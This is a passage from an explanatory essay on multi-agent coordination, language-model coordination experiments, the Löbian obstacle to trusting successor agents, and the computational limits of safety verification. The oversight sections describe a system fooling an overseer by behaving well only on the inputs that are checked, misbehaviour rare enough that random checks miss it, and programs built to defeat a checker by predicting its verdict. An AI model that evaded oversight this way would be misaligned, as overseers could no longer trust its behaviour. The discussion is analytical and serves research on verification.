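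In a second version, agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option so far. Pairs one order apart again scored 75 and two order-1 agents again scored 0, but the other mismatched pairs averaged between 12 and 22. Those agents kept alternating together until the counts were nearly even. The model then chose almost at random, which sometimes broke the deadlock.

The researchers also used two navigation tasks, in which agents cross a grid to separate targets without colliding, and a version of the video game Overcooked, in which they cook and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. In the narrower grid, one agent has to step away from its own target to let the other past. The table gives the range of average completion times in steps, with unfinished attempts counted as taking the maximum number of steps.

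| Task | Limit | Pairs one order apart | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider grid | 30 | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrower grid | 30 | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked | 100 | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

These effects are very large, but they depend on how consistently the agents behave. In the A-or-B game, two agents that each tossed a coin after a failure and repeated their choice after a success would lose one round on average and score about 70, without modeling each other.

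### Estimating a partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order during the game. It simulates three possible partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each one mispredicts the real partner's action. One version always uses the simulation with the fewest errors. In the A-or-B game, this version scored 75 with order-0 and order-2 partners but 70 with an order-1 partner, because it starts by assuming its partner is order 0 and needs one failed round to correct itself.

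Two copies of this agent scored 0 when paired. Both start by assuming an order-0 partner, so both stay. Each sees the other stay, concludes that it faces an order-1 agent, and switches. Each then sees the other switch, which is evidence against order 1, so both return to assuming an order-0 partner. Because they learn from the same evidence in the same way, they always make the same choice.

The second version picks a simulation at random, favouring those with fewer errors. Each wrong prediction multiplies a simulation's weight by about 0.37. This version scored slightly lower with order-0 and order-2 partners, at about 73 points, but two copies of it averaged 68 because their random picks soon differed.

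According to Mu and colleagues, matching orders matters less when several actions would fit with the partner's, and when agents are less consistent in choosing the best one. To test this, they added a third option, C, and raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9. Two order-1 agents then averaged 54 points instead of 0. The score for an order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent, supposedly a good match, fell to between 47 and 61, depending on which agent took which role. Because the researchers changed both conditions at once, the results don't show how much each contributed.

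### Common knowledge

Two agents stuck in the A-or-B game could solve their problem if one sent the message "I will take A" and both were sure it had arrived, but the right kind of certainty is hard to achieve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

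An announcement can change what people do even if everybody already knew its content. Suppose two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each guest can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, which both messy guests already knew because each could see the other. The cook then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and reached for a napkin at the first ring. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. With three messy guests it takes three rings, and so on. This works only if all the messy guests reason correctly and can rely on the others to do so.

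Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how large the gap can be between common knowledge and something that looks very close to it. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a version with two generals who must decide separately whether to attack an enemy. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy gets −2, whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are these:

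| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only the first of two generals learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message is lost. If each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, an average of 99 messages arrive before the exchange ends.

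If both generals are perfect reasoners, and this is common knowledge, neither ever attacks. The argument goes one message at a time:

1. If the enemy is strong, the first general holds back.
2. A second general who has received nothing thinks that the enemy is almost certainly strong, and holds back too.
3. Suppose the first general has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that the second general received nothing is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25 percent. In that case the second general holds back, so attacking is worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51. The first general holds back.
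4. A second general who has received one message, but no answer to the confirmation, faces the same odds about the first general, and holds back.

Every further message leaves its sender in the same position, so the same argument applies however many messages are sent. A more reliable network doesn't help either. Even if only one message in a billion got lost, a missing reply would still be slightly more likely to mean that the general's own last message was lost than that the reply was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* reaches the same result with payoffs of 2, 0 and −4.

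If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium worth 1 to each general. But even after a hundred messages, which give them about a hundred levels of "I know that you know", the generals act as though no message had arrived. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way.

The automatic confirmations cause much of the trouble. Suppose the first general's computer sends one message and the second's never replies. If the second general attacks whenever the message arrives, the first general's expected payoff from attacking is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so both can attack in equilibrium. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explained this with common p-belief, a weaker condition than common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief when each player assigns it at least probability p, each assigns at least probability p to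 the other doing so, and so on. When p is high enough, common p-belief can support coordination even where common knowledge is unattainable.

### Why limited reasoners can attack

Strzalecki showed that players who reason only a limited number of steps can coordinate even when they exchange confirmations. Suppose that players who take no steps always attack. A one-step player expects this, and so attacks unless the enemy is strong or no message has come. Deeper players need more messages because they worry that their partners might hold back, and no single number of messages is enough for every player. If every player believes that the other is exactly one step behind, a ten-step player needs about five messages and a hundred-step player about fifty.

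More realistic beliefs remove this problem. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a deep player expects to meet a mixture of shallower ones. Let q be the share of partners who would hold back if the player's last message had got lost, and suppose that all partners would attack if it had arrived. Attacking is then worth

1 − 3 × 0.5025 × q

which is positive when q is below about 0.66. A general therefore attacks if slightly more than a third of possible partners are prepared to do so, and Strzalecki proved that after some fixed number of messages this is true for players of every depth.

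If people reason an average of 1.5 steps, as Camerer and colleagues estimated from their behaviour, one message is enough for the second general to attack. First generals who reason three or more steps wait for a confirmation, but they make up only about 19 percent of the population, too few to deter any second general who has received a message. Knowing this, any first general who has received a confirmation also attacks.

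Strzalecki found that if perfect reasoners make up less than a third of the population and know their share, they too attack after enough messages. Unlimited depth of reasoning therefore prevents coordination when players are sure that their partners also have it, but not by itself.

The result holds only if the shallowest players attack more than two thirds of the time. Many level-k models assume that such players choose at random, which here means attacking half the time. Attacking would then be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to a one-step player, so one-step players would hold back, and so would all deeper players.

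People do coordinate in such games, at least at first. In an experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003, very few people held back in the early repetitions, and nobody did after six or more messages. But with practice they waited for more and more messages, until they were waiting for more than the experiment allowed and coordination collapsed. Strzalecki leaves open whether they were learning about the other players or thinking harder about the game.

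Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that even fully rational generals can attack. He points out how odd it would be for them to tell their queen that seventeen messages weren't enough. He thinks the mistake is assuming that their rationality is common knowledge. He proved that if the chain of "each believes that the other believes" about their rationality stops at any finite level, rational generals can attack without common belief that they will. On this account, Rubinstein's result holds only for idealised generals whose rationality is common knowledge, and such generals may never exist.

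### Conventions that strangers do not share

Unlike the generals, agents that trained separately may not understand each other's messages. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of coordinating with a partner one has never met or trained with. Researchers often study it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give hints about colour or rank so that the team can build five stacks in the right order. The maximum score is 25.

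An agent usually learns such a game through self-play, practising with itself as the partner. It can reach superhuman scores this way, but partly by inventing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. An equally well-trained agent may use a different code, in which case the hint misleads it.

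*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play never settles on the tenth, because it can always agree with itself on a lever worth more. But two strangers have no way to agree on one of nine identical levers. If both choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, whereas they would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth.

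Their method, other-play, leads agents to that choice. In training, an agent plays with a copy of itself whose view of the game has randomly swapped labels, limited to swaps that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over all such swaps φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy. A preference for the third of nine identical levers is useless in this training, because the partner's third lever is usually a different one. In Hanabi the swaps exchange colours, so a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working. Hu and colleagues found that separately trained other-play agents scored higher together than separately trained self-play agents. In a preliminary test, other-play agents also scored higher with people than the best self-play agents did.

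Other-play doesn't remove every convention. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that its agents tend to hint a card's rank to signal that it is safe to play. Ranks aren't interchangeable as colours are, because players have to play the cards in rank order.

Off-belief learning, a successor from 2021, goes further by having the agent interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint of "blue" then conveys only that the card is blue, so there is no private code to misunderstand. However, according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained by such methods fail with partners that do use conventions, though they score well with one another.

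### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models can play a game from a written description without being trained on it. In principle, they could also recognise that they share no convention with a stranger. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests whether they do, using a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob at no loss of points by switching a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or earn half a point by not guessing.

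Two players who agree on what the light means earn 10. For strangers, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good, so a guess from the signal is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. The models' instructions were to aim for high scores with independently developed partners, but mixed pairs still averaged well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was better, then settled on "on means cat" as the usual reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered "on means dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong.

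Playing with an identical partner didn't solve this problem. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent. It then switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The model acted as though it and its copy shared a convention, but it had no consistent one.

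Greater general capability did not reliably prevent failure. The small model Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of the animal. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Labels can also help agents that don't know each other coordinate. In a related game, models that wrote programs to play for them independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical order, and coordinated almost perfectly. Older methods that ignore labels settle for a safer, lower reward. But translation can change alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, while *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German, so two agents that both rely on alphabetical order could reach opposite conclusions when given translations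 of the same game.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared principle instead of a shared convention. Their first version was a short instruction to avoid actions that rely on an arbitrary code or division of roles. Models given this instruction consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. Across nine games, it lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six and of GPT-5.2 in five. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to form a convention as they played, a drawback that off-belief learning shares.

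### Choosing the same word

A signal in the cat-and-dog game has no natural meaning. In other cases, the players can find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both of them, if each works out what the other knows. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store and have to think of the same obvious meeting place.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game of this kind. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. The best word depends on who knows what, and the instructions tell both players this.

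| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | Stitches |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel |
| Zero-knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle |

In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor has to choose the surgeon's word instead of "fabric". In the zero-knowledge condition, each player has to ignore its own profession because the other cannot know it.

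The experiment covered 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, agreed on the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in less than half of the symmetric games and in about 20 to 30 percent of the asymmetric ones, where they usually made the tailor's mistake. In the zero-knowledge condition, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 percent of games.

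Those percentages count only the expected word, although two players who both choose "fabric" also win. Rocca and colleagues treat such matches as accidental, but they have no human results to show whether "bicycle" is the obvious choice. In the zero-knowledge games, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession, as if the other player could see it. Asking for more reasoning tended to reduce accidental matches, but increased expected matches only in the most capable models. In many failed games, a model correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word.

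## Why a reasoner cannot certify one as strong as itself

Two drivers can pass each other safely without a guarantee about how the other thinks, but an agent that hands its decisions to another agent has more reason to want one. The best-known argument that it can't have one comes from mathematical logic. It begins with an agent that wants to build a successor exactly as strong as itself, so it applies first to agents of equal strength and only then to unequal ones.

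### What Peano Arithmetic can prove about itself

Peano Arithmetic consists of rules for counting, adding and multiplying whole numbers, and the principle of induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to each statement and each proof. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "P has a proof" becomes a statement about numbers, which Peano Arithmetic can express. Logicians write this statement as □P.

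Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in Peano Arithmetic". If Peano Arithmetic proved G, a calculation could confirm the proof, so Peano Arithmetic would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it doesn't prove G. This argument can be formalized in Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves that if it is consistent, then G has no proof. Since "G has no proof" is equivalent to G, Peano Arithmetic would prove G if it could also prove its own consistency. Therefore, if it is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every consistent system that includes Peano Arithmetic and has axioms a machine can list.

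Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, generalises this result:

if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P

Let P be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove "if Peano Arithmetic proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P. If P is instead "0 = 1", the quoted statement amounts to saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

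*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P", or □L → P. Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, then Peano Arithmetic proves □L → P, because that is what L states. It also proves □L, by checking the proof of L. So it proves P.
2. Peano Arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □P.
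3. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved L.
5. It can check that proof, which gives □L, and step 3 then gives P.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that design other agents. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

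The successor will meet situations that its designer can't foresee, so the designer can't check its actions one at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents work on this problem by the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They use the term "Vingean reflection" for reliable reasoning about a more intelligent future version of oneself. Such reasoning has to be abstract because the designer can't predict the successor's exact actions, just as a weaker chess player can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Vingean reflection*, in the proof setting this means that the designer may mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe".

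The designer might try to prove that statement as follows:

1. The successor takes b only if it has proved from T that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the successor takes b, b is safe.

The designer can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe. Suppose pressing a red button would be a disaster. If T is sound, it doesn't prove that pressing the button is safe, so it can't prove step 2 for the button either. The designer therefore can't rule out that a successor with the designer's axioms will prove the button safe and press it. A successor with additional axioms is no easier to approve, because it can still use every proof in T.

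The designer can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the extra assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. Trust then descends one level per generation:

1. An agent that uses T₃ assumes that everything T₂ proves is true, so it can complete step 2 for a successor that uses T₂.
2. The T₂ agent can approve a T₁ agent in the same way.
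3. The T₁ agent can approve a T₀ agent.
4. The T₀ agent has no such assumption to rely on, and can't approve a successor that uses even its own axioms.

Starting from T₁₀₀ only postpones the end to the hundredth generation. The obstacle appears as soon as the successor equals the agent in logical strength, whatever their computing budgets. A T₁ agent can approve a T₀ agent with a million times its own memory and speed, but it can't approve an exact copy of itself.

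### Certifying less than soundness

The argument assumes that the designer must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Proving something weaker, such as that the successor will never get a sum wrong, is just as hard. A consistent system that includes Peano Arithmetic proves the right answer to every sum, so it can't also prove a wrong one, while an inconsistent system proves everything, including wrong answers. Proving that T never gets a sum wrong is therefore equivalent to proving that T is consistent. Limiting the length of proofs does change the theorem, which matters for programs that read each other's code.

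A guarantee can also be conditional. In 1938 Gödel showed how to turn any contradiction in standard set theory plus the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, into a contradiction in standard set theory alone. The proof that this works needs only Peano Arithmetic, which is far weaker than either system. So an agent can prove that if its own axioms are consistent, so are those of another agent with more axioms, but it can't prove outright that the other agent's axioms are consistent.

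Even an unconditional proof of consistency would not be enough to justify trusting an agent. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent after adding the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". An agent with this extra axiom would be consistent but wrong, and might wait forever for a computer search to find a contradiction that doesn't exist.

In other cases, neither of two systems includes the other. For example, in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano Arithmetic consistent using a system that has much less ordinary induction than Peano Arithmetic but adds a form of induction along a far longer ordering. An agent that lacks some of another's axioms can therefore still prove the other consistent if it has a suitable axiom that the other lacks.

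The designer could also require the successor to submit a proof before each action. The designer would then not need step 2, because checking a proof from its own axioms that b is safe is enough to establish that b is safe. This method certifies individual answers rather than the reasoner that produces them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes self-modifying software that works this way. A program can propose changes to its own interpreter, but a gate admits a change only with a machine-checked proof that everything that already worked will still give the same result. One admitted change makes a number multiply the numbers listed after it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

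A language model far more capable than the gate that checks its work can write both the change and the proof, and nobody needs to trust the model. But the proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and users still have to trust the small program that checks the proof. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, the designer would also have to remain available to check every action, which defeats much of the purpose of having a successor.

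### Trust without proof

Few real agents act only on proof. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that practical systems would, but studied proofs because they seemed the best available model of abstract reasoning about another agent. An agent that acts on probabilities may avoid the obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on that observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They define trusting another agent as not wanting to modify it when given the chance. A design "tiles" if agents of that design trust their later selves, so that the design repeats over time like tiles on a floor. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number u for how good an outcome is.

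Suppose such an agent can either fix its later choice now or leave the choice to its later self. A simple version of the central assumption is

E(u | the later choice is whichever action rates best) ≥ E(u | the later choice is a), for every action a

where E is the agent's present expectation. If the agent believes this, it can't expect to gain by forcing a particular action on its later self, even though it doesn't know which action that self will choose. The result requires several further assumptions, and covers only self-modifications that change a single decision.

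Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge how much their central assumption requires. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. This is nearly the detailed foresight that a less capable agent is supposed to lack. Their definition of trust also requires less than certification, since an agent may leave another alone simply because it sees no way to improve it.

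Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals more directly with limited reasoning. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or refute them. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, and the method adjusts them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs. If Pₙ is its probability on day n and Pₘ its probability on a later day m, then, roughly,

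Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

for every statement φ and large enough n. If it supposes that more thought will make it over 90 percent sure of a statement, it is already about 90 percent sure on that supposition. A reasoner with a smaller computing budget can thus defer to one with a larger budget without predicting its conclusions.

This is a narrow exception to the idea that a weaker reasoner can't justifiably trust a stronger one. The stronger reasoner here is the same method after more computation, rather than a separate agent with its own goals. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that logical induction doesn't yet support the decision theory their results need.

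### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Philosophers and game theorists often describe ideal agents with a logic in which □P means that an agent knows or believes P. Ahrenbach shows that the most popular of these logics collapse if the agents can understand sentences about their own knowledge. The proof of Löb's theorem needs four things: a self-referential sentence like L, the ability to draw conclusions from what one knows, knowledge of every theorem of the logic, and positive introspection, which means that an agent who knows P also knows that it knows P.

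S5, the most common logic of knowledge, supplies the last three. It also includes a truth axiom, □P → P, because nobody can know something false. Once a self-referential sentence is added, Löb's theorem and the truth axiom together imply □P for every P, so the agent knows everything, including that 0 = 1. KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires only that an agent's beliefs be consistent, but adding the same sentence still makes the agent believe everything.

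Banning self-referential sentences would be awkward, partly because common knowledge is defined self-referentially: P is true, and everybody knows this very sentence. Ahrenbach therefore proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with relaxed axioms. A logic that keeps the first three ingredients and still requires consistent beliefs must give up positive introspection, so its agents can believe something without believing that they believe it.

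Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a logic of knowledge can be contradictory even without introspection. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction of this kind. If I knew it, it would be true, so I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know it, which is what the sentence states. I have now proved the sentence, so if I know everything I can prove, I do know it, which is a contradiction. A logic of knowledge that keeps the truth axiom (whatever is known is true) must therefore limit either self-reference or the rule that agents know every theorem.

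Such logics also don't help an agent that acts only on proofs from ordinary axioms. For that agent, positive introspection is a fact about arithmetic, because anyone can check a proof by calculation.

### One checker for every program

A separate set of arguments comes from the limits of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, proving that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, can be easy to decide.

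The proof in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds, for each puzzle, a program that searches for a solution and opens a safe if it finds one. The program must never open the safe, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A checker that recognised every safe program would therefore also recognise every puzzle without a solution, which Turing's theorem rules out.

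Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must back each verdict on a program with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper can confirm every violation of "never open the safe" by running the program until the safe opens, but no method can confirm every program that obeys the rule without also passing one that breaks it. The gatekeeper cannot always confirm compliance with, or violations of, two other rules: that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and that the program must eventually answer every request.

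Any sound rulebook, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, fails to approve some safe program of about its own length. That program searches for the rulebook's approval of itself, does something unsafe if it finds that approval, and otherwise does nothing. If the rulebook approved the program, it would be approving an unsafe one, so a sound rulebook can't approve it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Anyone who knows the rulebook is sound can use this reasoning to certify the program. A longer sound rulebook can approve it too, but will miss another.

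Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, bases an argument on the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Here x records an AI system's input, its output and the policy it has to follow. The theorem is that no sound system of axioms can prove a statement of the form

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

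once n is large enough. Suppose that a program that lists every proof in the system takes 10,000 bits, and n is a million. Writing down n takes only about 20 more bits. If the system proved such a statement, the program could search for the first one and output its x. It would be a description of x only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, although K(x) is supposedly over a million.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex outputs that comply. That doesn't follow, because the unprovable part of the statement is the claim about complexity. If the policy is that the output must end in 0, a checker can verify any output by reading its last digit, however complex the rest is. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which also assumes that such proofs exist.

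The sound results rule out a single method that is always right about every program, however powerful the overseer. They don't imply that any particular system is impossible to certify, although some are certainly hard. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture. The Linux kernel's checker for small extension programs avoids the problem by admitting only programs it can prove safe, which means it also rejects some safe ones.

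Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. But at all eight time limits tested, every checker that took less than the full time allowed was wrong about the program written to defeat it. Each of these programs obtained the checker's verdict on itself and then did the opposite.

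One of Pérez-Acle's results does depend on how the checker's memory compares with that of the programs it checks. For programs that use at most m bits of memory, a checker that always gives the right verdict must itself use more than m − c bits, where the constant c depends on the length of the checker's code. If the checker uses no more than that, some program in the group has room to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A larger checker can avoid errors by simulating each program until its state repeats, but this may take around 2^m steps, or roughly a trillion for m = 40.

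This is the closest the computational arguments come to showing that a weaker reasoner can't certify a stronger one. It concerns computing budget and applies only to a checker that must reach a verdict on every program. A checker with a smaller budget can still be right every time it answers if it is allowed to decline some cases. The program that defeats the checker must also contain the checker's code, or at least be able to reproduce its verdicts.

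### Too weak to see or too strong to certify

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines Gödel's and Rice's theorems to argue that scalable oversight faces a dilemma. An overseer weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations. An overseer strong enough to catch them all would itself be a general AI that needs another overseer to certify it, and so on.

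In the first half of the dilemma, a weak overseer is one that sees the system's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs, chosen in advance. A system can fool this overseer by behaving well on those inputs and badly on another, but the overseer fails because its observation is limited, not its reasoning. Even a brilliant overseer would be fooled if it could see only those inputs. A simple overseer that reads code can sometimes certify behaviour on infinitely many inputs. For example, it can establish, without running the program, that a program that only loads the number 7 and returns it will never open the safe.

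A fixed set of inputs is also easier to evade than an unpredictable one. If a system misbehaves on 1 percent of requests, the probability that 500 random checks all miss it is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. But random checks are unlikely to catch a system that misbehaves only on one rare request.

The second half rests on a theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, if rewriting can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The argument then assumes that every overseer rewrites itself in a way that can make it unsafe and is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory.

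The first of those assumptions barely separates strong reasoners from weak ones, because a laptop and the data centre running the largest AI model both count as Turing-complete if memory is unlimited. The second is avoidable, since an overseer can be a fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any feasible time. He also accepts that no universal theorem can determine whether a particular system will become unsafe.

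The dilemma also assumes that an overseer must work out for itself whether the system is safe. In Amin's software, the gate's own rules can change with approval from a gate one level up, but the small program that checks the proofs is trusted throughout. Because that program only checks proofs, it can be far weaker than the language model that proposes a change, and the gate will still block any change that breaks the stated rule. This works only where someone can state the rule precisely and the stronger system can produce a proof. Interactive proofs relax these conditions by letting the checker ask questions.

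## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from approving a successor as strong as itself, can also help two equally strong programs cooperate. The setting is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. As in the first table, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

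In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, but so are two copies of a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 0.

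This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or translates it into another programming language, the programs no longer match and both defect.

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. If two such programs meet and ε is 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each program before it copies that move. An opponent that always defects gets 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

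### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that use proofs instead of simulations. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its search has no limit, so no real computer could run it. Critch and colleagues analysed two programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters:

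- DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.
- CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

With a budget of 10 characters, neither program can prove anything, so against a program that always defects, CupodBot(10) cooperates and gets −1, as in the earlier example, while DupocBot(10) defects and gets 0. No opponent can exploit DupocBot at any budget, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too, and a sound system proves only true statements. If its budget is too small, it only misses chances to cooperate. By the same reasoning, CupodBot never exploits anyone, but it can be exploited when its budget is too small.

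Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This is counterintuitive because it seems that neither can go first, in which case both searches would run out and both programs would defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

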